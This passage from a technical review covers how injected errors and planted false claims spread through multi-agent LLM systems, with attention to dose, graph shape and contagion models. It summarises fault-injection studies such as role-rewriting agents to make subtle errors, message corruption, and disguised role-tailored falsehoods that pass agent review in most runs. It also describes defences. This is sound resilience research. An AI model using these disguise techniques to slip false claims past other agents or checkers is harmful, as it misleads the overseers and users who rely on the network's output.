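Comparisons between graphs should also control for the number of messages. In a ring of six agents, an agent that writes to all its neighbours sends two messages per round, but in a full mesh of six it sends five. If the full mesh spreads more errors, the reason may be the extra messages rather than the arrangement of the links. One way to control for this is to have every agent send the same number of messages in both graphs, for example two per round to randomly chosen neighbours. If each message had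 a one in three chance of transmitting the error, an agent with the error would pass it to an average of two thirds of an agent per round in either graph, as long as the recipients did not already have it.

Niu and colleagues show that with a fixed budget per sender, the threshold at which an error starts to grow doesn't depend on the number of links, provided the agents are equally susceptible. They also simulated networks of 32 agents, counting a run as an outbreak if at least seven became infected. With fixed exposure per link and medium susceptibility, outbreaks rose from 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours per agent to 19.6% with 30. With a fixed budget per sender and high susceptibility, outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% across the graphs, so the graph's shape still had some effect. An organisation that moves from a ring to a full mesh may send more messages in total, in which case the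 comparison with fixed exposure per link is relevant too. The experimenter should state whether the experiment fixes exposure per link or the budget per sender.

The injection point should rotate through the agents and, for faults in messages, through the links. Niu and colleagues started the error at each of their six agents equally often. Rotation avoids comparing a chain attacked at its end with a star attacked at its centre. Results should also be reported separately for each position, because an average over a six-agent star combines five workers with one manager and would understate how serious an error at the manager is. For message faults, success rates by stage would have shown immediately that Flat's advantage was confined to I4.

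If an extra route in a graph seems to protect against a fault, a further run should inject the fault on that route too. Zhou and colleagues found the limit of Flat's resilience with only 18 such runs.

A published result should include a list of the graph's links taken from the logged inputs, the seed agent or faulty link, the number of messages each agent sent, and the agents whose output counted. A name such as "star" or "flat" is too vague to replace that list. For example, *NetSafe*'s star apparently had twice as many links as a plain star.

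## Choosing the dose

With the graph and the injection point fixed, the experimenter still has to decide how much error to inject. A network that copes with one wrong date in the researcher's notes may fail when all four agents read a false register entry. The dose has at least six dimensions:

| Dimension | Smaller dose | Larger dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity within a message | One wrong date in the notes | Every date wrong |
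| Share of messages | One of the researcher's ten messages | All ten |
| Number of faulty agents | The researcher | The researcher and the writer |
| Breadth of exposure | Only the researcher reads the false entry | All four agents read it |
| Duration | The first register search | Every search |
| Plausibility | The company opened in 2087 | The company opened in 1987 |

An error's distance from the truth and how easy it is to reject don't combine into a single number. For example, the year 2087 is further from the truth than 1987, but it probably does less damage because it's easier to reject.

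Greater severity can also turn one kind of fault into another. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* simulates a wrong output by replacing about 35% of the words in a tool's reply. It avoids values near 100% because a fully garbled reply usually fails the software's format check, and the run would then test a malformed reply instead of a wrong one. It sets delays to 30 seconds, half the connection's time limit, because a delay beyond the limit would amount to a lost reply.

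### Rewriting an agent or its messages

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) controlled two of these dimensions separately. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were in common use in 2024, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current agents.

AutoTransform and AutoInject are two methods for making agents faulty. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role description. The model identifies the agent's task, lists errors that other agents would be likely to miss, and changes the description so that the agent does its usual job but makes such errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and rewrites its messages. It selects each message with probability $P_m$ and replaces a share $P_e$ of its lines or sentences with faulty ones. By default, $P_m$ is 1.0 and $P_e$ is 0.2, so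 every message from the faulty agent has errors in a fifth of its lines or sentences.

The researchers tested six systems, each with one faulty agent:

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | All four |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Programming |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | All four |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | Programming |
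| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One of two debaters | All four |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | All four |

The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations of ambiguous sentences, and 80 judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better. All scores run from 0 to 100.

### One dose is one point on a curve

Huang and colleagues varied the two rates on the programming problems, using GPT-3.5. These are the averages over the six systems:

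| Share of messages ($P_m$) | Share of lines in each ($P_e$) | Lines spoiled overall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 64.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 60.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% | 52.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 53.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 53.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 39.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 29.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 22.7 |

(The paper's table has 48.44 for the default dose, but the six scores beside it average 39.1.)

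They conclude that more faulty messages do more harm than more errors per message. This holds when starting from the lightest dose, where tripling the share of faulty messages lowers performance by 13.0 points and tripling the share of faulty lines in each message lowers it by 6.8. But when every message is faulty, tripling the share of faulty lines lowers performance by 16.4 points, so the effect of each share depends on the level of the other.

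Testing at a single dose can also make two systems look equally resilient when they respond differently at other doses. At the default dose, MetaGPT and AgentVerse both lost 23.2 points. At the lightest dose, MetaGPT gained 2.4 points (four problems) and AgentVerse lost 3.1. At the heaviest, MetaGPT lost 43.3 and AgentVerse lost 34.8.

At very light doses there is a ceiling effect: most systems keep nearly all of their score, so the experiment can't tell them apart. At heavy doses there is a floor effect, because a score can't fall below zero. Without faults, MetaGPT solved only 50.0% of the problems, so it could lose at most 50 points, while Self-collaboration started from 76.2%. At the heaviest dose, Self-collaboration lost more points than MetaGPT (57.9 against 43.3) but a smaller share of its original score (76% against 87%). Reporting the clean score, the faulty score and the difference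 lets readers make both comparisons.

The floor on accuracy can be well above zero. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed at around 31% with one to four adversaries when the system weighted agents by their reliability, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. The questions come from a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. If they have the usual four options, guessing would score about 25%, so accuracy may have stayed flat partly because it had little room to fall.

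*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares no faults with a single fault level of 0.2, which can show that faults do harm but not whether the harm grows steadily or suddenly as the level rises. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the agents with ones told to lie. Four doses are enough to reveal a sudden increase in harm, but not the exact dose at which it begins.

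### Forty bad lines in ten messages

Suppose a faulty agent writes ten messages of 20 lines each. The experimenter can corrupt 20% of the lines in every message (4 × 10 = 40 bad lines) or every line in 20% of the messages (20 × 2 = 40 bad lines). The total is the same, but the two doses are easy to tell apart in practice.

Say the receiver checks three random lines of each message and recognises any bad line it reads. It always catches a completely corrupted message. It catches a message with four bad lines only about half of the time:

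$$1-\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19}\times\frac{14}{18}\approx 0.51$$

On average, about five of the ten lightly corrupted messages get through, containing about 20 bad lines in total. None of the completely corrupted messages get through. If each message goes to a different agent, light corruption reaches ten agents, compared with two for complete corruption.

The share of messages corrupted also affects whether an agent can get a clean version by asking for a new one. The replacement will be faulty too if the injector corrupts every message, but it will probably be clean if the injector corrupts each message with a probability of 20%. This may be why corrupting a few messages more heavily did little extra damage in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, who suggest that agents notice heavy errors and ask for corrections.

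Their table includes two pairs of doses with equal totals. With errors in 12% of lines, the average score was 47.5 when the errors were spread over more messages and 53.8 when they were concentrated in fewer. At 8%, the averages were almost identical, but only because of Self-collaboration, which scored 65.9 with the spread-out errors and 39.0 with the concentrated ones. In the other five systems, spreading the errors did more harm at both totals. The reason for this difference between systems is unclear, but the average alone would hide it.

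### Plausible errors and helpful ones

Huang and colleagues also varied the type of error while keeping the rates at their defaults. Syntactic errors, which break the rules of the programming language, lowered the average score from 64.7 to 47.8. Semantic errors, which leave code that looks normal but does the wrong thing, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, lowered it from 64.7 to 39.1.

Self-collaboration accounts for much of this gap. It runs code through an external compiler that catches broken syntax, so it scored 75.6 with syntactic errors, almost its clean score, but 40.9 with semantic ones. Without Self-collaboration, the average gap shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.4, and SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntactic errors than with semantic ones. A plausible error is therefore a larger dose for some networks than for others, depending on what they check automatically. Wording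 can also hide an error. In one of the researchers' examples, agents found a bug in a piece of code but overlooked it once a comment said that someone had fixed it.

Some injected errors raised the score. In one Camel run, AutoInject added a mistake just below one the agent had already made. The other agent objected to the new mistake, and the rewrite fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a bad answer can disrupt a debate that has become repetitive. MAD gained up to 12.1% on the chatbot judgments with GPT-3.5, but there were only 80 judgments, so the gain amounts to a handful of items. A light dose may therefore measure how often an error triggers a useful review, while a heavier dose of the same error measures damage.

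### Differences between structures and two remedies

Averaged over both models and both injection methods, the linear systems lost 23.7 points, the flat ones 10.5 and the hierarchical ones 5.5. (The abstract gives these as percentages, but they are points on the 0–100 scale.) The researchers attribute the hierarchical systems' smaller loss to their higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer. Hierarchical systems also lost the least with Llama 3.1 70B, although flat systems lost more than linear ones when AutoInject supplied the errors.

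The average loss also varied by task, with 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in chatbot judgments and 4.7 in translation. These figures are hard to compare, because one wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one wrong phrase still gets partial credit. The chatbot judgments also had little room to decline, because the systems using GPT-3.5 scored only 46.3 without faults, and random guessing among the three possible labels would score about 33.

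Huang and colleagues then tested two remedies. Challenger adds a few lines to every agent's role description that encourage it to question what others send. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. On the programming problems, Self-collaboration scored:

| Remedy | Without faults | With AutoTransform | With AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
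| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together, the remedies recovered 96.4% of the loss from AutoTransform and about 93% of the loss from AutoInject. Camel also improved. These are large gains from simple changes, but the AutoInject result applies to the default dose, where a fifth of the lines are wrong. The remedies might do much worse when errors are rarer and harder to spot.

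### The dose ordered and the dose delivered

AutoTransform gives the experimenter little control over the dose. When the researchers used it to tell GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of the lines of code, the agents put them in 1.6% on average. When told 40%, they averaged 9.5%, with individual results ranging from 0% to 90%.

This makes it difficult to compare models. AutoTransform lowered scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, while AutoInject lowered them by similar amounts, 12.1 and 11.3 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop under AutoTransform to GPT-4o's greater skill at following instructions, including the instruction to make subtle errors. On this explanation, GPT-4o gave the other agents a larger dose of errors, so the larger drop doesn't show that it is less resilient.

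Counting the faults that actually occurred is sensible, but the count can also mislead. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* defines the dose as the number of faults the injector fired during a run. Of 450 runs with the injector active, 55 had a dose of zero. In 29 of these the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never fired. Task scores fell by 60% over all 450 runs and by 67% when the zero-dose runs were excluded.

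Among the completed runs with at least one fault, additional faults made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.06 points on a ten-point scale for each extra fault (95% interval −0.004 to 0.12). Most runs had a permanent fault that affected every tool call from the first one, so the harm occurred immediately. The number of faults also depended partly on the agent's behaviour, because an agent that kept calling tools collected more faults. Such an agent may also have gathered more partial results.

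Comparing runs by their assigned dose avoids this problem. The count of delivered faults is still useful for finding runs in which the treatment never happened. This experiment provides almost no evidence about duration, because 99.5% of the faults that fired were permanent. To study duration, the experimenter would have to randomly assign runs to receive one, three or ten faulty calls.

### The same error for one agent or for all

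Yu and colleagues varied how many agents received an injected error. The injector made a small, fluent change to the text, such as a different name, date or quantity. Under common exposure, every agent that read the shared input received the altered text, while under localised exposure only one agent did. The experiments used HotpotQA questions, three models (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B) and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a limited number of rounds, and a mesh.

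Averaged over the six workflows, common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Localised exposure lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Without faults, the largest model was the most accurate in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure.

Most of this difference probably has little to do with how errors spread between agents. Under common exposure, no agent has to pass the error on, because all of them read it at the source. There may also be nobody left with the correct text, as when Zhou and colleagues corrupted every path that carried the evidence. Localised exposure leaves intact copies with which other agents can correct the mistake. (Refusing to answer counted as wrong, so some of the loss may come from agents that noticed a contradiction and declined.)

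The effect also depends on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, the mesh fell from 38% to 8% under common exposure, while the feedback loop fell only from 34% to 28%. At 8%, the mesh had little room to fall further under a stronger dose.

These two doses don't show the shape of the curve between them. Suppose six agents read the shared input and an error given to any one of them lowers performance by 3 points. If the effects add up, giving the error to all six lowers performance by 18 points, which is within the range that Yu and colleagues measured. But a majority vote could produce similar endpoints with a differently shaped curve. If five agents vote and the non-faulty ones are always right, one or two faulty agents change nothing, and a third overturns every decision. Exposing two, three and four agents would distinguish the two cases.

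Research on social conventions suggests that such thresholds also occur without a formal vote. A committed minority can overturn an established convention once it reaches a critical mass, which theoretical models put at 10% to 40% of the population, according to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that in populations of 100 to 10,000 Qwen agents, the outcome at critical mass becomes more predictable as the population grows. Results from a network of six agents may therefore vary considerably between runs near its threshold, so the experimenter needs more repetitions there.

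### One faulty agent in three and in ten

If an experiment tests whether larger networks are more robust by putting one faulty agent in each network, the share of faulty agents falls as network size grows. One agent is a third of a network of three and a tenth of a network of ten. If the larger network does better, the reason may be its smaller share of faulty agents.

A vote on a yes-or-no question shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and each faulty agent always votes for the wrong answer:

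| Agents | Majority right, none faulty | One faulty | One third faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| 9 | 98% | 94% | 66% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 99% | 68% |

Larger networks seem almost unaffected when only one agent is faulty, but size barely changes the result when the share of faulty agents is held constant. The honest agents are equally good at detecting false claims in every row.

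*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the share of adversarial agents at one third in networks of 10 and 20 agents. *TodyComm* (2026) tests both a constant share and a rising one. With 60% of the agents under attack, accuracy stayed fairly stable as the network grew from 6 to 20 agents, but it fell when all the added agents were adversaries.

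Keeping the share of faulty agents constant isn't always the right choice either. In a chain, one faulty agent can spoil the result no matter how many others there are, so the number and position of faulty agents may matter more than their share. In the programming test by Huang and colleagues, Camel lost 32.9 points with one faulty agent out of two, MAD lost 8.5 with one out of three, and MetaGPT lost 23.2 with one out of five. MAD's judge also received input from a debater that wasn't faulty, which probably helped more than you'd expect from the ratio alone.

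Adding a second faulty agent also changes which jobs are affected. In Huang and colleagues' test of AgentVerse on the 50 arithmetic questions, the score was 28 without faults and 20 when AutoInject corrupted the solver. It fell to 14 when the critic was also corrupted, and to 12 when the planner was corrupted instead of the critic. The researchers conclude that planners have more influence, but on 50 questions the difference between 14 and 12 is a single question. Their AutoTransform results support the claim better, with a score of 14 when the solver and critic were corrupted and 2 when the solver and planner were.

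Two faulty agents may also reinforce each other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares an attack in which one compromised agent introduces false claims with one in which two compromised agents make matching claims. The second attack has both more attackers and more apparent agreement, so a run with two attackers whose claims don't match would show how much of any difference came from the agreement.

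### When the fault copies itself

Self-replicating text creates new sources as it spreads, so the initial dose may have little effect on the final result. Suppose that the number of infected agents doubles every round in a network of 128. One seed agent leads to full infection after seven rounds, and four seed agents lead to it after five, so the larger dose speeds up the spread but doesn't change the final coverage. An experimenter who measured coverage after three rounds would find 8 infected agents with one seed and 32 with four, and might wrongly expect the fourfold difference to last.

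The dose matters more when the infection is dying out. If each infected agent infects an average of 0.5 other agents, one seed agent leads to an average of two infected agents in total, including itself, and four seeds lead to eight. The total is proportional to the dose as long as the network is large enough that the outbreaks don't overlap.

More seed agents also make a growing infection less likely to die out early by chance. A larger dose therefore infects more agents on average over many runs, mainly because more runs have an outbreak. Reporting the share of runs with an outbreak separately from the size of those outbreaks distinguishes the two effects.

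To measure the effect of the initial dose, the experimenter has to vary the number of seed agents while keeping the network and the number of rounds fixed. The small and large workflows in *Share-Borne AI Virus* don't allow this comparison, because they differed in more than the number of planted files.

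## Contagion equations fitted to agent networks

The spread of an error through an agent network slows as more of the messages go to agents that already hold it. Without this slowdown, an error that doubled its reach every round would fill a network of five agents within three rounds. Epidemiologists describe both the growth and the slowdown with equations in which each person's risk depends on how many of their contacts are infected. Xie and colleagues adapted these equations to agent networks and fitted them to the spread of planted text in four communication graphs.

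If the equations hold, an experimenter could use the graph and two numbers estimated from a few runs to predict whether a small error will grow. The fits look good, but they fall well short of showing that such predictions would work.

### One round of the model

The model follows a single false claim, such as the founding year 1987. For each agent $i$ and round $t$, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim. This probability changes from round to round according to two parameters. The transmission parameter β is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim causes the agent reading it to adopt the claim. The correction parameter δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether by forgetting it, checking a source or receiving a correction.

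Suppose the checker reads messages from the researcher, which certainly holds 1987, and from the writer, which holds it with a probability of 50%. If β is 0.37, the researcher's message fails to convince the checker with a probability of 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. The writer's message fails with a probability of 1 − 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.815. If the two messages work independently, both fail with a probability of 0.63 × 0.815 ≈ 0.513, which leaves the checker a 48.7% chance of adopting the year. The general formula is

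$$f_i(t) = 1-\prod_{j \in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads. Only an agent that doesn't already hold the claim can newly adopt it, so the full update is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr) f_i(t)$$

If the checker already had a 20% chance of holding 1987 and δ is 0.025, its new probability is 0.975 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.487, or about 58%.

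Coverage is the average over all $n$ agents:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as coverage that stays above a preset threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds. Because coverage is based on probabilities from many runs, a value of 60% could mean that three of five agents hold the error in every run, or that all five hold it in 60% of runs and none hold it in the rest. With a threshold of 50%, both cases would count as a false consensus.

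### When a small error grows

At the start nearly every agent is clean, and it rarely happens that two messages both succeed with the same reader. The product formula is then close to a simple sum, β times the probabilities of the agents that agent $i$ reads. For the whole network this gives

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here $A$ is a table of links, with a 1 where one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and $I$ carries each agent's own probability forward.

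How fast this grows depends on the spectral radius of the table, written ρ(A). Suppose one agent starts with a token, and in each round every agent replaces each token it holds with one token for each of its readers. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of tokens grows per round in the long run. In a full mesh of five agents, every token becomes four each round, so ρ is 4. In a star with four outer agents, the centre turns one token into four, and the outer agents send those four back in the next round. The total quadruples every two rounds, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, the token moves down the line and disappears after the last agent, which has no readers, so ρ is 0.

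The early growth factor per round is therefore (1 − δ) + βρ(A). It is above 1, and a small error grows, when

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

For the five-agent mesh, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The growth factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455, so while an error is rare, the number of agents affected would grow almost two and a half times each round. But errors don't stay rare in such a small network, so growth slows. If every agent starts with a 20% probability of having the error, the full equation gives coverage of 41%, 68%, 88% and 95% over the first four rounds. Constant growth would give 49% after one round and an impossible 121% after two.

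The condition is also easy to meet when agents seldom correct themselves. With δ = 0.025, a claim that convinced only 1% of readers would pass it in the mesh, since 0.01 × 4 is more than 0.025. The number of agents holding the claim would then grow by 1.5% a round, or about 8% over five rounds, which is too little to notice.

### The fits

Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per graph. They planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected in a round if its output contained the exact codeword. They searched a grid of values for β and δ and kept the pair whose predictions came closest to the measured average coverage.

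| Graph | β | δ | Typical error of the fit | Final coverage | ρ(A) | Early growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 3 points | 100% | 2 | 2.34 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 points | 92.0% | 0 | 0.995 |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 7 points | 82.3% | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | 0.98, or 1.83 to 2.45 |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 points | 98.2% | 4 | 2.46 |

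(The last two columns follow from the lists of links. In the third graph, each of the four possible return links had a 30% chance of being there, so the spectral radius depends on the draw. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.)

They also tried a formula that adds up an agent's exposure and converts the sum into a probability with an exponential. It did about as well in the mesh but missed by 13 points in the chain. An agent in a chain reads only one other agent, and under the exponential formula a single message can convince at most 63% of readers, even with β at its maximum of 1.

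A codeword is useful as a tracer because no agent would write it by accident. Other quantities can appear without any transmission, so measuring their spread requires a control. *Contagion Networks* (2026) fits a coefficient for how strongly one agent's preferences as an evaluator influence another's, and reports an average of 0.202. When coin flips replaced the evaluators, the coefficient was still 0.134, so about two thirds of the apparent contagion would have been there with no preferences to transmit.

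But the calibration uses the kind of word matching that Xie and colleagues reject in their own definition of adoption, so its β is a copying rate. An agent that copies 92% of codewords might well question a false year instead of believing it.

A close fit is also easier to achieve than it looks, because each fit adjusts two numbers to four averages, and coverage that rises and levels off is easy to match. The model also starts every agent at the same probability, the coverage measured in the first round, so it doesn't distinguish the seed agent from the others. In the chain, the seed agent comes first and reads no other agent's output, so its probability in the model can only fall, even though it received the codeword. From a common start of 20%, the fitted values would give a final coverage of 71% instead of the measured 92%. The reported fit is close enough that the start must have been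 roughly 45% or more, which means that more than two of the five agents, on average, held the codeword before the fit begins.

### A chain with no loops

The chain in this experiment has no return links, so its spectral radius is 0. Because 0 is less than the δ of 0.005, the condition predicts that the codeword will die out, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

The mathematics is correct, but the spectral radius describes growth that can continue indefinitely, and an error in a chain eventually runs out of agents. With only five agents and a β of 0.92, it can still reach all of them. The full equations allow this spread, and only the spectral-radius shortcut misses it. But people would want to use the shortcut on new systems, and many working networks are pipelines. It would rate the company report chain as safe however readily its agents accepted errors. For a pipeline, it makes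 more sense to multiply the probabilities along the line. At 0.92 per link, an error has a 72% chance of crossing four links on a single pass.

Adding one return link to the chain raises ρ from 0 to 1 and changes the prediction from no growth to rapid growth. But measured coverage was ten points lower in the graph that allowed return links than in the plain chain.

### The risk ratio and the correction parameter

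Xie and colleagues also divide the two sides of the condition to get a risk ratio, βρ(A)/δ. For the mesh, the ratio is 1.48/0.025, or about 59. If δ were 0.015, a change of one step in the finer search they describe, the ratio would be 99. For the star, the fitted δ is zero, so the ratio is undefined. They recognise the problem and advise using the inequality when δ is close to zero.

In an unlimited network, the 59 would be a reproduction number, since each infected agent would cause 1.48 new infections per round for the average of 40 rounds that it holds the error. The experiment had five agents and lasted five rounds, so it provides almost no information about what happens over 40 rounds.

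The near-zero values of δ may also be partly due to how infections were recorded. Once all five agents in a trial held the codeword, Xie and colleagues recorded full infection for every remaining round so that the plateau would appear in the averages. The data therefore couldn't show whether an agent would have dropped the codeword later.

### Separate parameters for separate graphs

Xie and colleagues treat β as a property of the agents and the graph $A$ as a separate source of risk, but the fitted β is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the mesh. Separating the two would be useful because one could then measure β once and change only $A$.

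The chain's β would be far off if used to predict coverage on the mesh. From a common start of 20%, it predicts 64% coverage after one round, while the mesh's own β gives 41%. This kind of test matters more than a close fit, since anyone who uses the model on a new graph has to predict coverage before measuring it.

One likely reason is the assumption that contacts are independent. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads four infected colleagues has an 84% chance of adopting the error in that round. If the four messages are near copies, an agent that ignores one may ignore them all, and the chance would stay at 37%. A fit that assumes independence would then have to lower β to match the data. Agents that read four messages may also pay less attention to each. (The bias can go the other way too. Four colleagues who seem to agree might persuade an agent that would have questioned any one of them.)

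The model also uses the same β and δ for every agent. In the company report network, that would make the checker as easy to convince as the writer, even though the checker is there to catch the writer's errors.

### A planted notice in six frameworks

The other experiments used working frameworks with three or four agents: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and Camel as meshes. Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the entry agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as infected when it passed on the notice in its output.

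In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up infected. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did, with large differences between runs. The infection advanced one agent at a time in the chains, while in the stars it jumped as soon as the central agent was infected. Teams with a reviewer did no better. These rates include the entry agent, which had the notice in its instructions and was one of only three or four agents in each team. If it always counted as infected, the rate for the other three LangChain agents was about 86%.

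The gap between manager and worker seeds in the two stars is a harder test for the equations. Seeding the manager gave an infection rate of 100%, while seeding a worker gave 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues explain the gap with the principal eigenvector of the graph, a set of weights measuring how much a seed at each position contributes to the fastest-growing pattern of spread. The weights rank the manager first, but in a star of four agents its weight is only 1.7 times a worker's, while the measured rates differ by factors of 6 and 10.

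The full equations do worse. With the values fitted to the star, an error that starts with one worker in a team of four should reach 88% of the agents after three rounds and 96% after four. Perhaps managers believe workers much less readily than workers believe managers, in which case the model needs at least two values of β. Workers also act only when the manager calls on them, so an error planted in a worker may enter late and have little time to spread. (In a team of four, the seed agent alone would make up 25%. Rates of 10% and 16% must therefore leave the seed out, use some other denominator, or include runs in which the worker never took up the planted error.)

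To compare early with late correction, Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted the rounds that the error had already contaminated. The averages were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9, respectively. They see this as evidence of inertia, meaning that a false consensus gets harder to reverse as agents build on it. That's plausible, since by step 6 a design, some code and a test plan may all depend on the error. But the count only covers rounds contaminated before the correction, so it would rise with later intervention even if every correction worked perfectly. A better measure would be the share of corrections that succeed at each step. The equations don't model inertia either, because δ is constant across rounds.

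### Plain and disguised errors

In further experiments, Xie and colleagues planted the error in an ordinary message instead of an agent's instructions. They used 20 data analysis tasks, 20 multi-step mathematics tasks and 20 knowledge questions. They ran every task three times for each framework and each version of the error, and recorded the share of runs whose final product contained the error.

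A false claim stated plainly reached the final product in at most 12% of runs, except in MetaGPT on the mathematics tasks, where the figure was 46.7%. The researchers then framed errors to suit the agents' roles and usual concerns. Errors framed this way reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs outside CrewAI. CrewAI's rate was lower, at 32% to 52%, although it has the same star shape as LangGraph, where nearly all of these errors reached the final product.

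This contrast is more informative than the fits because only the presentation of the error changed, while the frameworks and graphs stayed the same. In the model, the disguise raises β, lowers δ or does both, so each parameter depends on the kind of text as well as on the agents reading it. A β measured with a codeword therefore doesn't apply to a false claim, let alone a well-disguised one. The gap between CrewAI and LangGraph suggests that the graph also leaves out something else, probably how each framework routes and reuses messages.

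Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of confirmed ones, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote the message. It kept the error out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how much it checked. When agents reviewed their own output instead, the error was kept out in 32% of runs. When the researchers turned off blocking but left detection on, it was kept out in only 3%.

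### A model with lasting corrections

In Xie and colleagues' equations, an agent that drops the error is immediately as easy to infect as before. This is unrealistic for a checker that has opened the register and noted down 1978. The model by Niu and colleagues has four states instead of two: an agent has not met the claim, has received it without using it, asserts it or passes it on, or has rejected it and still has the correction at hand. An agent that loses the correction, for example when the note drops out of its context, becomes susceptible to the claim again.

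For identical agents with a fixed amount of exposure per link, the growth condition is

$$R = q\,\tau\,\rho(A) > 1$$

where $q$ is the chance that an exposure leads an agent to adopt the claim and pass it on, and τ is the average number of times an infected agent exposes one neighbour before somebody corrects it. The form is the same as Xie and colleagues' risk ratio, with $q\tau$ in place of β/δ. The benefit of the extra states is that they separate the remedies. Checking facts in advance and rejecting a claim before repeating it both lower $q$, while correcting infected agents faster lowers τ.

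Niu and colleagues also set a minimum number of links, because agents need them to compare answers. Their benchmark gives each agent its own opinion and one from each neighbour. Every opinion is independently right 65% of the time, and the agent goes with the majority. To be right 90% of the time, it needs 17 opinions and therefore 16 neighbours. To keep errors from growing, it must have fewer than $1/(q\tau)$ neighbours. With 32 agents, equal numbers of neighbours and τ = 0.12, the two requirements combine like this:

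| Chance of adoption per exposure ($q$) | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Most neighbours without growth | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 31 (all others) | 16–31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 24 | 16–24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12 | None |

As the last row shows, no arrangement of links meets both requirements if agents are gullible enough. Meeting both then requires changing the agents or how they communicate.

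These inputs are illustrative, and the accuracy requirement depends on the opinions being independent. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 17 opinions are copies of one, the majority is right 65% of the time, and adding neighbours can't raise that to 90%. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their result also assumes that every link runs both ways, so it doesn't apply to one-way pipelines, where the spectral condition works least well.

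The simulations suggest that the threshold at $R$ = 1 is not sharp in a small network. At medium susceptibility ($q$ = 1/3), outbreaks rose from 4.6% of runs at $R$ = 0.64 to 19.6% at $R$ = 1.20. With $q$ = 2/3, they rose from 26.6% at $R$ = 1.28 to 58.4% at $R$ = 2.40. Most errors still died out when $R$ was slightly above 1, and a few spread widely when it was well below.

### Error scores that fall along a chain

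Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, start from a different quantity and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split each agent's text into claims, compare these with reference facts, have a language model judge them as well, and combine the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. Their equation links the score $h_i$ of the $i$-th agent in a chain to that of the agent before it:

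$$h_i = \alpha\,h_{i-1} + c + \text{noise}$$

Here α is the fraction of the previous score that carries over, and $c$ is what the original prompt adds at every step, for instance through vague wording. If α is between −1 and 1, the average score settles at $c/(1-\alpha)$. With α = 0.6 and $c$ = 0.1, it settles at 0.25. Errors can therefore persist in a stable chain because each agent adds new ones.

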